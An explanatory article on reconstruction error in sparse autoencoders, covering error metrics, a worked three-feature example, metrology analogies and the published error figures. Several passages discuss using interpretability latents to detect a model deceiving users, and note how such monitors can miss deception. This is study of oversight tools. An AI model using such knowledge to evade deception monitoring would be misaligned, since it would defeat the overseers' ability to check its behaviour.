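# Reconstruction error in sparse autoencoders: how far it can distort interpretability findings

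## What does a sparse autoencoder do, and how is its error measured?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger network as a short list of components. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs, use SAEs mainly on language models. They look for components that a person can describe in words, such as "Arabic script" or "the Golden Gate Bridge", to follow what a model represents as it processes text. The technique spread quickly after 2023. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released SAEs for every layer of five of Google's Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

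When the SAE rebuilds the internal state from its list, the result only approximates the original, so anyone who draws a conclusion from the list has to judge whether the difference matters.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. Many SAEs work on the residual stream, the running vector that every layer takes as input and adds to. Others work on the output of a single component within a layer.

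Examining one neuron at a time, that is, one entry of the vector, mostly fails because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) found a single neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review of the field, concludes that attention heads and whole layers are also poor units of analysis.

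The usual explanation begins with the linear representation hypothesis. Call any property that the model represents a feature. The hypothesis holds that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and that an activation is roughly the sum of these directions, each scaled by the strength of its feature:

x ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where the f's are feature values and the w's are directions. Combining concepts then amounts to adding vectors, and a more intense concept contributes a longer vector. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". A weak version of the hypothesis covers some features and a strong version covers all of them. Sharkey and colleagues report that the strong version is false for some models, while the weak one has support from several lines of work, including the apparent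 success of SAEs.

A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. In superposition, a network uses this extra room to represent more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training small networks to store five features in two dimensions and varying how often each feature was present. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

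Superposition causes interference, because a measurement along one feature's direction also picks up part of every other feature whose direction overlaps with it. Interference stays low as long as features are sparse, since rare features seldom occur together. If a layer holds more features than neurons, some neurons have to be polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, rotating two perpendicular feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features without any superposition. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about how much of their toy-model result carries over to real networks, so SAEs rest on a hypothesis with good but incomplete support.

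### The encoder, the decoder and the training loss

If activations are sums of a few feature directions out of a great many, one can try to recover the directions and the amounts. An SAE does this in two steps:

code: z = σ(Ex + b)

reconstruction: x̂ = Dz + c

The encoder matrix E has one row for each unit of the SAE, and there are many more units than entries in the activation x. Each row yields a score for its unit, and the vector b shifts the scores. The selection rule σ then sets most of the scores to zero, which gives the code z. The decoder matrix D has one column per unit, and each column is a direction in activation space. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active units' columns, each weighted by its unit's coefficient in z, plus a constant vector c.

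A latent is one unit, with its direction and its coefficient. McDougall and colleagues use "feature" only for whatever the model itself represents, but Bricken and colleagues, like many others, also use it for latents. The full set of directions is the dictionary, and its size, or width, is the number of latents. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. The dictionaries in *Gemma Scope 2* have from about 16,000 to a million latents, with targets for L0 between 10 and 150, so a typical code is almost all zeros.

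Training adjusts the matrices and vectors to make the following quantity small on average over a very large sample of activations (8 billion in the work of Bricken and colleagues):

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the squared length of whatever the reconstruction misses. The second penalizes codes that use too many or too large coefficients, and λ sets its weight. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains that sparser codes usually mean worse reconstructions when the dictionary size and training method are fixed. A sparse code therefore leaves some error that more careful training does not remove. The SAE also learns from activations alone, because the standard loss contains nothing about the model's output or about human concepts.

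Three selection rules are common. ReLU sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. It is usually paired with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients (the L1 penalty), which also shrinks every coefficient, including those that should be large. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero, so L0 equals k by construction and no penalty is needed. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied TopK to GPT-4. JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, learns a threshold for each latent and sets any score below it to zero, leaving higher scores unchanged. Its penalty counts the active latents directly.

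All three rules use an encoder that is very simple for the task. Finding a sparse code for a given dictionary is a problem from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long sparse vector from a few measurements, and solving it exactly is NP-hard. Bricken and colleagues chose a single matrix multiplication followed by a cut-off partly because it scales to billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot use. But a simple encoder can fail to find a good code even when one exists.

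### A worked example

Take activations with two entries and a dictionary of three unit-length directions at 120 degrees to one another:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Shi and colleagues use this arrangement as an example, and Elhage and colleagues observed it in trained toy networks. Suppose the dictionary is perfect, meaning the model has three features, A, B and C, stored along exactly these directions. Suppose also that the encoder uses the same three directions and the ReLU rule, with no constant vectors.

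If A has the value 2, B has the value 1 and C is absent, the activation is 2d₁ + d₂ = (1.5, 0.87). The encoder multiplies it by each direction in turn and gets the scores 1.5, 0 and −1.5. ReLU sets the negative score to zero, so the code is (1.5, 0, 0). The reconstruction is 1.5d₁ = (1.5, 0), and the leftover vector is (0, 0.87).

B is missing from the code because its own component added 1 to its score and the overlap with A added −1, so the two cancelled. A comes out as 1.5 instead of 2. With this same dictionary, the code (2, 1, 0) would have reproduced the activation exactly, but the encoder did not produce it. A trained SAE has separate encoder directions and constant vectors, which can reduce this kind of interference.

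| Values of A, B, C | Activation | Code | Reconstruction | Leftover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 2, 1, 0 | (1.5, 0.87) | (1.5, 0, 0) | (1.5, 0) | (0, 0.87) |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The autoencoder works correctly when only A is present. But when all three features are equally strong, their directions add up to zero, so the activation is the same as if no feature were present. The code is empty and the reconstruction is perfect. Shi and colleagues note that no decoder of any kind can distinguish this case from one in which all three features are absent.

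### Three measures of the error

The reconstruction error is the leftover vector, x − x̂. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, use "dark matter" for the part of the activations that SAEs leave unexplained in this way. To turn many such vectors into one number, researchers usually compute the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

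Both sums run over a sample of activations, and x̄ is the mean activation of that sample. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than outputting the mean every time. Gao and colleagues report the same ratio as a normalised mean squared error, and other papers report "explained variance", which is 1 minus the FVU. For the three inputs in the table, the squared errors sum to 0.75 and the squared deviations from the mean to 2.67, so the FVU is 0.28. Dividing by the sum of the activations' squared lengths instead would give 0.11, so percentages from different papers are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

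FVU weighs all parts of the activation alike, whether or not later layers make any use of them. *Gemma Scope* (2024), the report on Google's earlier set of SAEs, notes that it leaves out the causal effect of the error on the model's predictions. To capture that effect, researchers run the model on a text, put x̂ in the place of x at one layer, and let the remaining layers continue from there. The spliced loss is the model's prediction loss in this run, where prediction loss (cross-entropy) is the average of −log p over all tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Papers mostly report the increase over an undisturbed run:

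increase = L(reconstruction) − L(clean)

*Gemma Scope* calls the increase "delta LM loss", and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls it "splice cost".

Loss recovered puts the same quantity on a scale by adding one more run, in which a vector of zeros replaces the activation. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out the procedure, with all the replacements at the layer on which the SAE was trained:

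loss recovered = (L(zero) − L(reconstruction)) / (L(zero) − L(clean))

A score of 1 means the model predicts as well with the reconstruction as with its original activations, and a score of 0 means it predicts no better than when those activations are replaced with zeros. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) include this score in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs, and *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) lists it as the "CE loss score". The score depends heavily on how much the zeros worsen the model's predictions.

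### From an activation to a conclusion

An SAE's output is a list of numbers, and a published finding is a sentence about a model. Four steps lie between the activation and the use that someone makes of the finding, and an error can enter at each:

1. Activation to code: the SAE turns the vector into a few active latents.
2. Code to label: someone decides what a latent stands for.
3. Label to claim about the model: the latent becomes evidence of what the model represents or does.
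4. Claim to safety conclusion: the claim supports a judgement that the model is, or is not, safe in some respect.

Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of networks in a similar way, into decomposition, description and validation.

Researchers cannot label latents by hand when there are thousands or more. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat matching latents to concepts as a separate problem from training the SAE. The common procedure is to show a language model some texts on which a latent is active, ask it for a description, and then test how well the description predicts the latent's activity on other texts. These descriptions tend to be too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a unit that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the explanation "stop" still scored well.

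Even a good label describes a latent only approximately. Bricken and colleagues examined a latent for Arabic script in detail. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. Arabic's share was 98% where the coefficient was high and only 25% where the latent was barely active. The latent was also inactive on some instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", where a different latent was active, so a researcher who inferred from its inactivity that there was no Arabic would sometimes be wrong.

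A correct label does not show that the model uses the feature, because an SAE trained on activations could pick up patterns in the text that play no part in the model's computation. Testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention. When Bricken and colleagues set the latent's coefficient to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens, which is direct evidence that the latent affects the output.

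Safety conclusions often rest on a latent not activating. Suppose a latent labelled "deception" never activates during a test, and a developer concludes that the model did not deceive anyone. That conclusion is justified only if the dictionary contains latents for every relevant kind of deception, and dictionaries have gaps. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lacked a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat data had one.

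Reconstruction error applies only to the step from activation to code, where it measures what the code fails to reproduce. It does not show whether the active latents match the features that are present. For the input with three equal features, the error was zero even though the code missed all three. Different codes can also reproduce the same activation equally well. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case of an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own direction, but it would reveal nothing about the structure of the model.

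## What would a theory of this instrument have to tell us?

Metrology, the science of measurement, has rules for drawing conclusions from a scientific instrument's readings. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) publishes the two standard references, a guide to uncertainty (the GUM) and a vocabulary (the VIM). The newest introduction to the guide, JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), counts computational processes as measurements and allows the measured object to be virtual. In principle, then, the rules extend to a program that reads a language model's activations.

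A theory of the apparatus must explain how an instrument turns what it measures into a reading, in enough detail to show how wrong the reading can be. For a pendulum, this theory fits on a page.

### Measuring gravity with a pendulum

Suppose someone wants to know the strength of gravity, g, in a laboratory, and has a pendulum, a ruler and a stopwatch. The measurand, the quantity one intends to measure, is g. Neither tool displays it. The ruler gives the pendulum's length L, the stopwatch gives the time T of one full swing, and a formula connects the two to g:

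T = 2π√(L/g), so g = 4π²L/T²

With L = 1.000 m and T = 2.006 s, g comes out at 9.81 m/s².

The philosopher Eran Tal separates an instrument's indications, such as the digits on the stopwatch, from measurement outcomes, which are claims about the object. According to Venner (2022), in *Notes on A Model-Based Epistemology of Measurement*, Tal's account starts from this distinction and requires a model of the measuring process to get from the indication to the outcome. Calibration supplies part of that model. The JCGM vocabulary defines calibration as first comparing the instrument's indications with standards of known value, then using the comparison to turn later indications into results. For the stopwatch, the standard could be a reference clock. Tal (2017), in *Calibration*, treats the whole procedure as a form of modelling.

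JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the core part of the guide, describes the traditional division of error into random and systematic components. Random error, such as that caused by an unsteady thumb on the stopwatch, varies unpredictably between readings and averages out over many of them. Systematic error remains after averaging. If the experimenter measures the length to the bottom of the pendulum's bob instead of its centre, and the bob has a radius of 1 cm, every result is about 1% too high, near 9.91. A hundred repetitions would agree with one another but share this error. Subtracting 1 cm from the length corrects the mistake once someone notices it. Until then, as JCGM points out, the mistake adds to the error but cannot be included in the stated uncertainty.

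Uncertainty is the spread of values that one could reasonably attribute to the measurand, given what one knows. An uncertainty budget lists the sources of that spread and gives each a size. Here the budget has two entries, 0.001 m for the length and 0.002 s for the period. The law of propagation of uncertainty combines them:

u(g)² = (∂g/∂L)² u(L)² + (∂g/∂T)² u(T)²

Each u is a standard uncertainty, expressed as a standard deviation, and each derivative gives the change in g per unit change in L or T. Because g is proportional to L/T², the law takes a simpler form in relative terms:

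(u(g)/g)² = (u(L)/L)² + (2u(T)/T)² ≈ (0.0010)² + (0.0020)² ≈ 0.0000050

The square root is 0.0022, and 0.0022 × 9.81 is about 0.02, so g = 9.81 ± 0.02 m/s². Effort is better spent on the period than on the length, because halving the period's uncertainty would reduce the total from 0.022 to 0.014, while halving the length's would reduce it only to 0.020.

This form of the law holds only if the input errors are independent. In an example from JCGM, a laboratory calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against one standard, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohm, and then connects them in series. Treating the ten errors as independent gives a total uncertainty of 0.32 ohm. The correct figure is 1 ohm, because an error in the standard shifts all ten calibrated values in the same direction.

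The pendulum formula is accurate only for small swings. If the pendulum swings 20 degrees to each side, the period grows by about 0.8% and the formula gives 9.66, an error of about seven times the stated uncertainty.

### Five requirements

We can trust the pendulum result to ±0.02 because we have five things. A theory of the SAE would need a counterpart of each.

1. A defined measurand. The pendulum measures g at one place. For an SAE, someone would have to specify what a code is a reading of, precisely enough to settle whether a given code is right.
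2. A model from the measurand to the reading. For the pendulum this is the formula for the period. For an SAE it would predict the code from the features that are present and their values.
3. An error budget. It would list every source of error in the code and its label, with a size for each. Reconstruction error is one candidate entry. Overlap between directions, missing latents and inaccurate labels are others.
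4. A rule that carries the error through to the conclusion. It would turn the budget into a statement such as "this latent misses at most 2% of the cases that its label describes".
5. A stated range of validity. It would specify the models, layers and kinds of text for which the other four hold.

The worked example with three directions at 120 degrees met the first two requirements because its features and encoder were both known. With a real language model, nobody knows the features in advance.

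Reconstruction error also differs from error in metrology, which is the difference between a result and the true value of the measurand (the quantity being measured). JCGM calls that difference an idealized concept that nobody can know exactly, but researchers can compute x − x̂ exactly because they already have the activation x. If the measurand is the set of features behind x, the metrological error is the difference between the SAE's code and those features.

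Much of an SAE's error is systematic. A trained SAE always gives the same code for the same activation, so repeated readings show no scatter. In the worked example, it would read A as 1.5 instead of 2 every time. All latents also share one encoder and one dictionary. As with the ten resistors, an error in the shared part can affect many latents at once, and averaging over them may not remove it.

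The fourth requirement is hard to meet because of the selection rule. The standard propagation law assumes that small changes in the input cause roughly proportional changes in the output, but with JumpReLU, a tiny change in a score can move a coefficient from zero to well above zero. JCGM offers ways to handle this. It accepts a measurement model that exists only as an algorithm, and allows experimenters to find the model's sensitivities by changing one input at a time. The JCGM introduction describes a second method, propagation of distributions, in which a computer draws many possible inputs and runs the model on each. This method would work with thresholds, but it needs probability distributions for the inputs, which have to come from the budget.

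Many conclusions from SAEs are also non-numerical. For example, "the model is deceiving the user" is normally a yes-or-no claim. The entry for "measurement" in the JCGM vocabulary excludes nominal properties like this one, which have no magnitude. The claim's uncertainty would be given as a false-alarm rate and a missed-case rate, as for a medical test, rather than as a value with a plus-or-minus.

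### Instruments that people trusted before their theory was settled

Few instruments met all five requirements when scientists began to rely on them. For example, scientists could not check that mercury expands evenly with temperature without a thermometer they already trusted. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault got around this circularity in the 1840s. Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with each other, reasoning that a type whose members disagreed could not be correct. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so he preferred air, without relying on a theory of heat. The test could only rule out types of thermometer, since instruments that share a fault will also agree. In Chang's account,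 scientists use a rough instrument to improve the concept of temperature, then use the better concept to improve the instrument.

The philosopher Ian Hacking made a stronger case against putting theory first. He held that experimentation "has a life of its own", largely independent of the theories around it (Simons and Vagelli, *Were experiments ever neglected?*). His main example, in *Representing and Intervening* (1983), is the microscope. Biologists had used microscopes for about two centuries before Ernst Abbe explained, in the 1870s, how diffraction forms the image. Hacking argued that their trust in the instrument had other sources. One was intervention, such as injecting a fluid into a cell and watching it arrive. Another was agreement between instruments that work on different physical principles. An electron microscope shows small dense bodies in blood platelets, and a fluorescence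 microscope shows the same arrangement of spots. Identical artefacts from two unrelated physical processes would be an extraordinary coincidence. Hacking also pointed to tiny metal grids that technicians make by shrinking a large drawing. Since they know what they drew, they can check whether the microscope shows it.

SAE researchers can use all three kinds of evidence to some extent. Setting the Arabic-script latent to zero, as Bricken and colleagues did, is an intervention in Hacking's sense. Agreement between methods is harder to obtain, because two SAEs trained on the same activations, with similar penalties and the same assumption that features are directions, are like two microscopes of the same make. A network with planted features is the counterpart of the metal grid, and running an SAE on a model with random weights is a further check.

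Hacking's argument works best for claims that something exists. The two microscopes give good grounds for believing in the dense bodies, but they do not show how many bodies both instruments missed. Similarly, an intervention on a latent shows that its direction affects the output, but not what else the model represented at that moment. An inactive "deception" latent is evidence that a model did not deceive anyone only to the extent that the latent rarely misses deception. Hacking's argument can therefore support many findings about individual latents, but conclusions drawn from a latent's inactivity still need an error budget or a direct estimate of the miss rate.

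*The Immortal Science of ML* (Andrews, 2025) argues that learning from data does not reduce the need for theory in machine learning, because every inference from data relies on background assumptions. Researchers who suppress theirs tend to mistake statistical artefacts for structure and arbitrary modelling choices for discoveries. This applies to SAEs, even though they learn their dictionaries without labels. An SAE's loss and architecture assume that activations are sparse sums of directions, so it will return a list of directions even if the model stores some property in another way.

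### Is there a true set of features to measure?

For SAEs, even the first requirement is in dispute. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, hold that a valid mechanistic explanation must refer to real entities within the model. On that view, there is a fact about which features a model has, and a code can represent those features correctly or incorrectly. But that fact can be hard to establish. They describe two research groups that studied the same algorithmic task and gave explanations of the same model that both appeared valid but proposed incompatible mechanisms.

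Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network has one correct decomposition. They compare this to biology, where a researcher may study an organ, a cell or a molecule, and no single level is the mechanism. They conclude that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. If they are right, "the features of this model" does not yet specify what to measure, because it leaves out the purpose.

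The word "feature" is also ambiguous. Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the part of the model that carries information, from its content, what the information is about. A direction in activation space is a vehicle, and the Golden Gate Bridge is a content. An SAE could find exactly the direction that a model uses while the label given to that direction misdescribes its content.

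One could avoid the dispute by defining features as whatever a particular SAE finds. This would be an extreme form of operationalism, the view that a concept means no more than the procedure for measuring it. Every SAE would then measure something different, and none could be wrong. Chang defends a milder operationalism that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*, does not reduce meaning to a measuring procedure. Identifiability theorems do not settle the dispute either, because they typically assume that a true dictionary exists and then give conditions under which the data determine it.

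In metrology, definitional uncertainty is the part of measurement uncertainty that comes from the limited detail in the definition of the measurand, the quantity being measured. JCGM describes it as the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that quantity. A wider dictionary or a longer training run could reduce reconstruction error to almost nothing without reducing definitional uncertainty.

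How much detail a definition needs depends on its use. JCGM notes that measuring a one-metre steel bar to the nearest micrometre requires specifying the temperature and pressure, while measuring it to the nearest millimetre does not. SAE researchers could likewise define a measurand for one claim at a time without first settling what all the features of a model are. For example, "whether the model represents deception" is too vague to measure, but they could get much closer to a measurand by asking whether the activations at layer 20 contain a direction that separates a specific set of lies from a specific set of honest answers, and whether removing it changes the answers. This question is narrower, and answering it would not show that the model has no other way of representing a lie.

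## How much of the activation is missing, and what is in the missing part?

Public SAEs leave roughly 5% to 40% of the variance in a model's activations unexplained. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is a ratio of squared lengths, so its square root gives the typical length of the error relative to the centred activation (the activation minus the mean activation). The error is about 32% as long as the centred activation at an FVU of 0.10, and 50% as long at an FVU of 0.25.

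### Published values

McDougall and colleagues plot FVU for the recent *Gemma Scope 2* suite and find it roughly equal for SAEs on the residual stream, attention outputs and feed-forward outputs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* gives exact figures for some of these SAEs, measured on Wikipedia text. It also covers Google's earlier *Gemma Scope*, the GPT-2 SAEs from Gao and colleagues, and Llama Scope, a set for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measures the public SAEs for Pythia, a family of small open models, on held-out text from the Pile, a large English text collection.

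| SAEs | Model | Layer | Width | L0 | FVU | Error length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 1B | 7 | 16k | 58 | 0.061 | 25% |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 1B | 13 | 16k | 61 | 0.124 | 35% |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 1B | 13 | 16k | 22 | 0.166 | 41% |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 1B | 13 | 64k | 60 | 0.113 | 34% |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 1B | 22 | 16k | 62 | 0.200 | 45% |
| Public Pythia | Pythia-70M | 3 | 32k | 16 | 0.125 | 35% |
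| Public Pythia | Pythia-70M | 4 | 32k | 16 | 0.148 | 38% |
| Public Pythia | Pythia-160M | 6 | 32k | 32 | 0.071 | 27% |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B | 21 | 128k | 58 | 0.175 | 42% |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 128k | 35 | 0.318 | 56% |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 | 8 | 128k | 32 | 0.146 | 38% |

Width is in units of 1,024 latents, and error length is relative to the length of the centred activation. The suites can't be ranked from this table because their models, texts and L0 all differ. Comparisons within a suite are safer. In layer 13 of Gemma 3 1B, cutting L0 from 61 to 22 raised the FVU from 0.124 to 0.166, while quadrupling the width lowered it only to 0.113.

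Some of the first SAEs for a large commercial model had errors of a similar size. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the widest with 34 million latents. Each SAE explained at least 65% of the variance, so its FVU was at most 0.35, and fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token.

### A few large values can hide most of the error

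Some published FVUs make an SAE look much more accurate than it is. In many language models, a few entries of the activation are enormous on a few tokens, often the first token of a text. Early feed-forward layers produce these massive activations, which cause later attention heads to attend to those tokens.

Variance depends on squared distances from the mean, so a handful of huge values can account for most of it. In the middle layers of ten models, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found 70% to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. This direction is the first principal component (PC1), the one along which the activations vary most. The total FVU is a weighted average of the FVU along PC1 and the FVU in all other directions:

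FVU(total) = w · FVU(PC1) + (1 − w) · FVU(rest)

where w is PC1's share of the variance. Suppose PC1 holds 90% of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it perfectly. If the total FVU is 0.05, then 0.05 = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × FVU(rest), so FVU(rest) is 0.5. An SAE that appears to explain 95% of the activation has missed half of everything outside one direction.

Real SAEs come close to this case, because error along PC1 is less than 0.3% of their total error. The paper's own SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B had a total FVU of 0.0004 and an FVU of 0.33 outside PC1, almost 900 times as high. For GPT-2, the figures were 0.004 and 0.14.

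Reconstructing PC1 accurately matters because the model's predictions depend on it. Fixing PC1 at its average value in Qwen-2.5-7B raised the prediction loss from 2.6 to 8.4. But PC1 carries little information about the text. In four text-classification tasks, such as recognising the sentiment of a review, a simple classifier reached an average accuracy of 86.2% with Qwen's full activations, 86.3% with PC1 removed and 38.7% with PC1 alone. Someone who uses an SAE to learn what a model represents about a text should therefore look at the error outside PC1.

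Measuring FVU outside PC1 changes some comparisons in the table. With 16k latents and an L0 of about 60, total FVU for Gemma 3 1B rises from 0.061 at layer 7 to 0.124 at layer 13 and 0.200 at layer 22. Outside PC1, the figures are 0.130, 0.274 and 0.273, so layer 22 is no harder to reconstruct than layer 13. In the older suites, FVU outside PC1 is typically only 2% to 5% higher than total FVU, although it is 56% higher in layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B.

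The choice of test text matters for the same reason. A public SAE for layer 6 of Pythia-160M had a total FVU of 0.024 on text cut into 128-token pieces, and 0.122 on 2,049-token pieces without separators between documents. Cutting text into shorter pieces creates more first tokens, which increases the number of massive activations. The FVU outside PC1 changed little, from 0.194 to 0.178. Li's figure of 0.071, for an SAE with the same model, layer, width and L0, lies between the two totals. A published FVU is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the text length and which tokens were counted.

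The paper's remedy is to subtract the PC1 component from each activation, train the SAE on the remainder, and add the component back to the reconstruction. This reduced the error outside PC1 by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by only 1% to 5% in the other models. Qwen's original SAE had wasted much of its capacity on PC1. Even on ordinary tokens, about 27 of its 64 active latents pointed partly along that direction, compared with one to three in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B. TopK training does not discourage this, because many different sets of latents can rebuild a single direction equally well. Standard SAEs with 64 active latents left 11% to 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, and most of that error must have a cause other than PC1.

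### Why wider dictionaries stop helping

The obvious remedy is a wider dictionary. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many widths and looked for a formula that predicts the error from the width. In a plain power law, every doubling of the width would remove the same fraction of the error, and the error would eventually approach zero. A power law with an added constant fitted better:

FVU(n) ≈ E + A · n^(−α)

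Here n is the width, and E, A and α are fitted to the results at a fixed L0. The second term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but E stays the same. In an invented example, E is 0.10, and the second term is 0.08 at 16,000 latents and halves with every tenfold increase in width. The FVU is then 0.18 at 16,000 latents, 0.14 at 160,000, 0.12 at 1.6 million and 0.11 at 16 million, so a thousand times as many latents would remove less than half of the error.

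E is a limit only over the range of widths that researchers can train in practice, since an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly. Gao and colleagues suggested that activations contain something denser than a sparse sum of features, such as random noise. Noise has no recurring directions for a latent to learn, so extra latents reduce the error on it very slowly, and the remaining error looks constant over any practical range of widths.

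We cannot tell from the constant alone what causes it. If it is noise, an SAE loses nothing of interest by ignoring it. But it may contain features in a form that SAEs cannot capture, and then conclusions drawn from the latents could miss something important however wide the SAE is.

### Predicting the error from the activation

To find out what the error contains, Engels and colleagues tested whether they could predict it from the activation x. They collected about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, discarding the first 200 tokens of each text because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. This also removed the first token, where many models have their massive activations. For each SAE, they fitted a matrix B on 150,000 activations to bring Bx as close as possible to the error x − x̂, then tested it on the rest.

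The prediction accounted for 15% to 72% of the error's variance (the R² of the regression), depending on the SAE. It worked less well for wider dictionaries and higher L0.

A missing feature would produce this kind of predictability. Suppose the dictionary has no latent for a feature with direction m, and the feature has strength s on the current token. If the SAE does everything else correctly, the error is s·m, which is also part of the activation x. If m is perpendicular to the other features, a matrix that projects x onto m returns the error exactly. A matrix cannot in general reproduce errors from the selection rule, because thresholding is not linear.

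The Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, but this shrinkage explains only part of the result. If the matrix were only scaling the reconstructions back up, its prediction would point in nearly the same direction as x, with a cosine similarity near 1. Engels and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.5.

They also predicted the squared length of the error, using a single vector a in place of the matrix. This worked better, with an R² between 70% and 95% in most layers and lower values in the first few and last few. Missing features would again explain the result. Suppose the error is a sum of perpendicular unit directions yᵢ with strengths wᵢ, so its squared length is the sum of the wᵢ². If each feature has the same strength sᵢ whenever it is present, then wᵢ² equals sᵢwᵢ, and the vector a = s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + … gives a·x = ‖x − x̂‖² exactly. If the strengths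 vary, the match is approximate. Simpler predictors, such as the identity of the token, the length of the activation or the model's loss on that token, did much worse in all but the earliest layers.

An accurate prediction of the error vector's length identifies which tokens the SAE reconstructs badly, but not what is missing from their reconstructions. It does show that the failures are systematic. Wider SAEs also mostly fail on the same tokens as narrower ones.

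### Linear and nonlinear error

The matrix B divides the error into two parts. The linear error is Bx, the part that a linear function of the activation can predict. The nonlinear error is the remainder, x − x̂ − Bx. The nonlinear FVU is the variance of this remainder divided by the variance of the activations.

In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, both middle layers, Engels and colleagues found that the nonlinear FVU stayed about the same as the dictionary grew at a fixed L0. Almost all of the improvement from extra latents came from a reduction in linear error. For example, a larger SAE might lower the total FVU from 0.20 to 0.15 by reducing the linear part from 0.10 to 0.05, while the nonlinear part stays at 0.10. The same pattern appeared on individual tokens. In the other layers they examined, the nonlinear part seemed to shrink somewhat as the dictionary grew, but too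 few SAEs were available to be sure.

Engels and colleagues tested whether the linear and nonlinear parts of the error differ in content. They took an SAE with 16,000 latents whose two parts were about equally large, and trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for the linear error reached an FVU of about 0.54, and the one for the nonlinear error about 0.59. The latents from the linear error also scored about 5 percentage points higher on an automated test of interpretability. In a separate comparison across 329 SAEs, the squared length of the nonlinear error was harder to predict from the activation, as one would expect if it contains fewer missing features. Both parts worsen the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

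These differences are all in the same direction, but the gap between 0.54 and 0.59 is small. The nonlinear error is not pure noise, since a sparse dictionary explained 41% of it. A sparse dictionary also left more than half of the linear error unexplained, so that part contains more than ordinary features that a wider dictionary would capture.

The names of the two parts can also mislead. Nonlinear error can occur even when all the model's features are linear. In the worked example with three directions at 120 degrees, the features were linear and the dictionary was perfect, but the encoder's threshold still caused an error. And noise would count as linear error if it were confined to its own set of directions, because a matrix could then pick it out.

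Engels and colleagues propose that the error has three ingredients:

error = features without a latent + dense components + error introduced by the SAE

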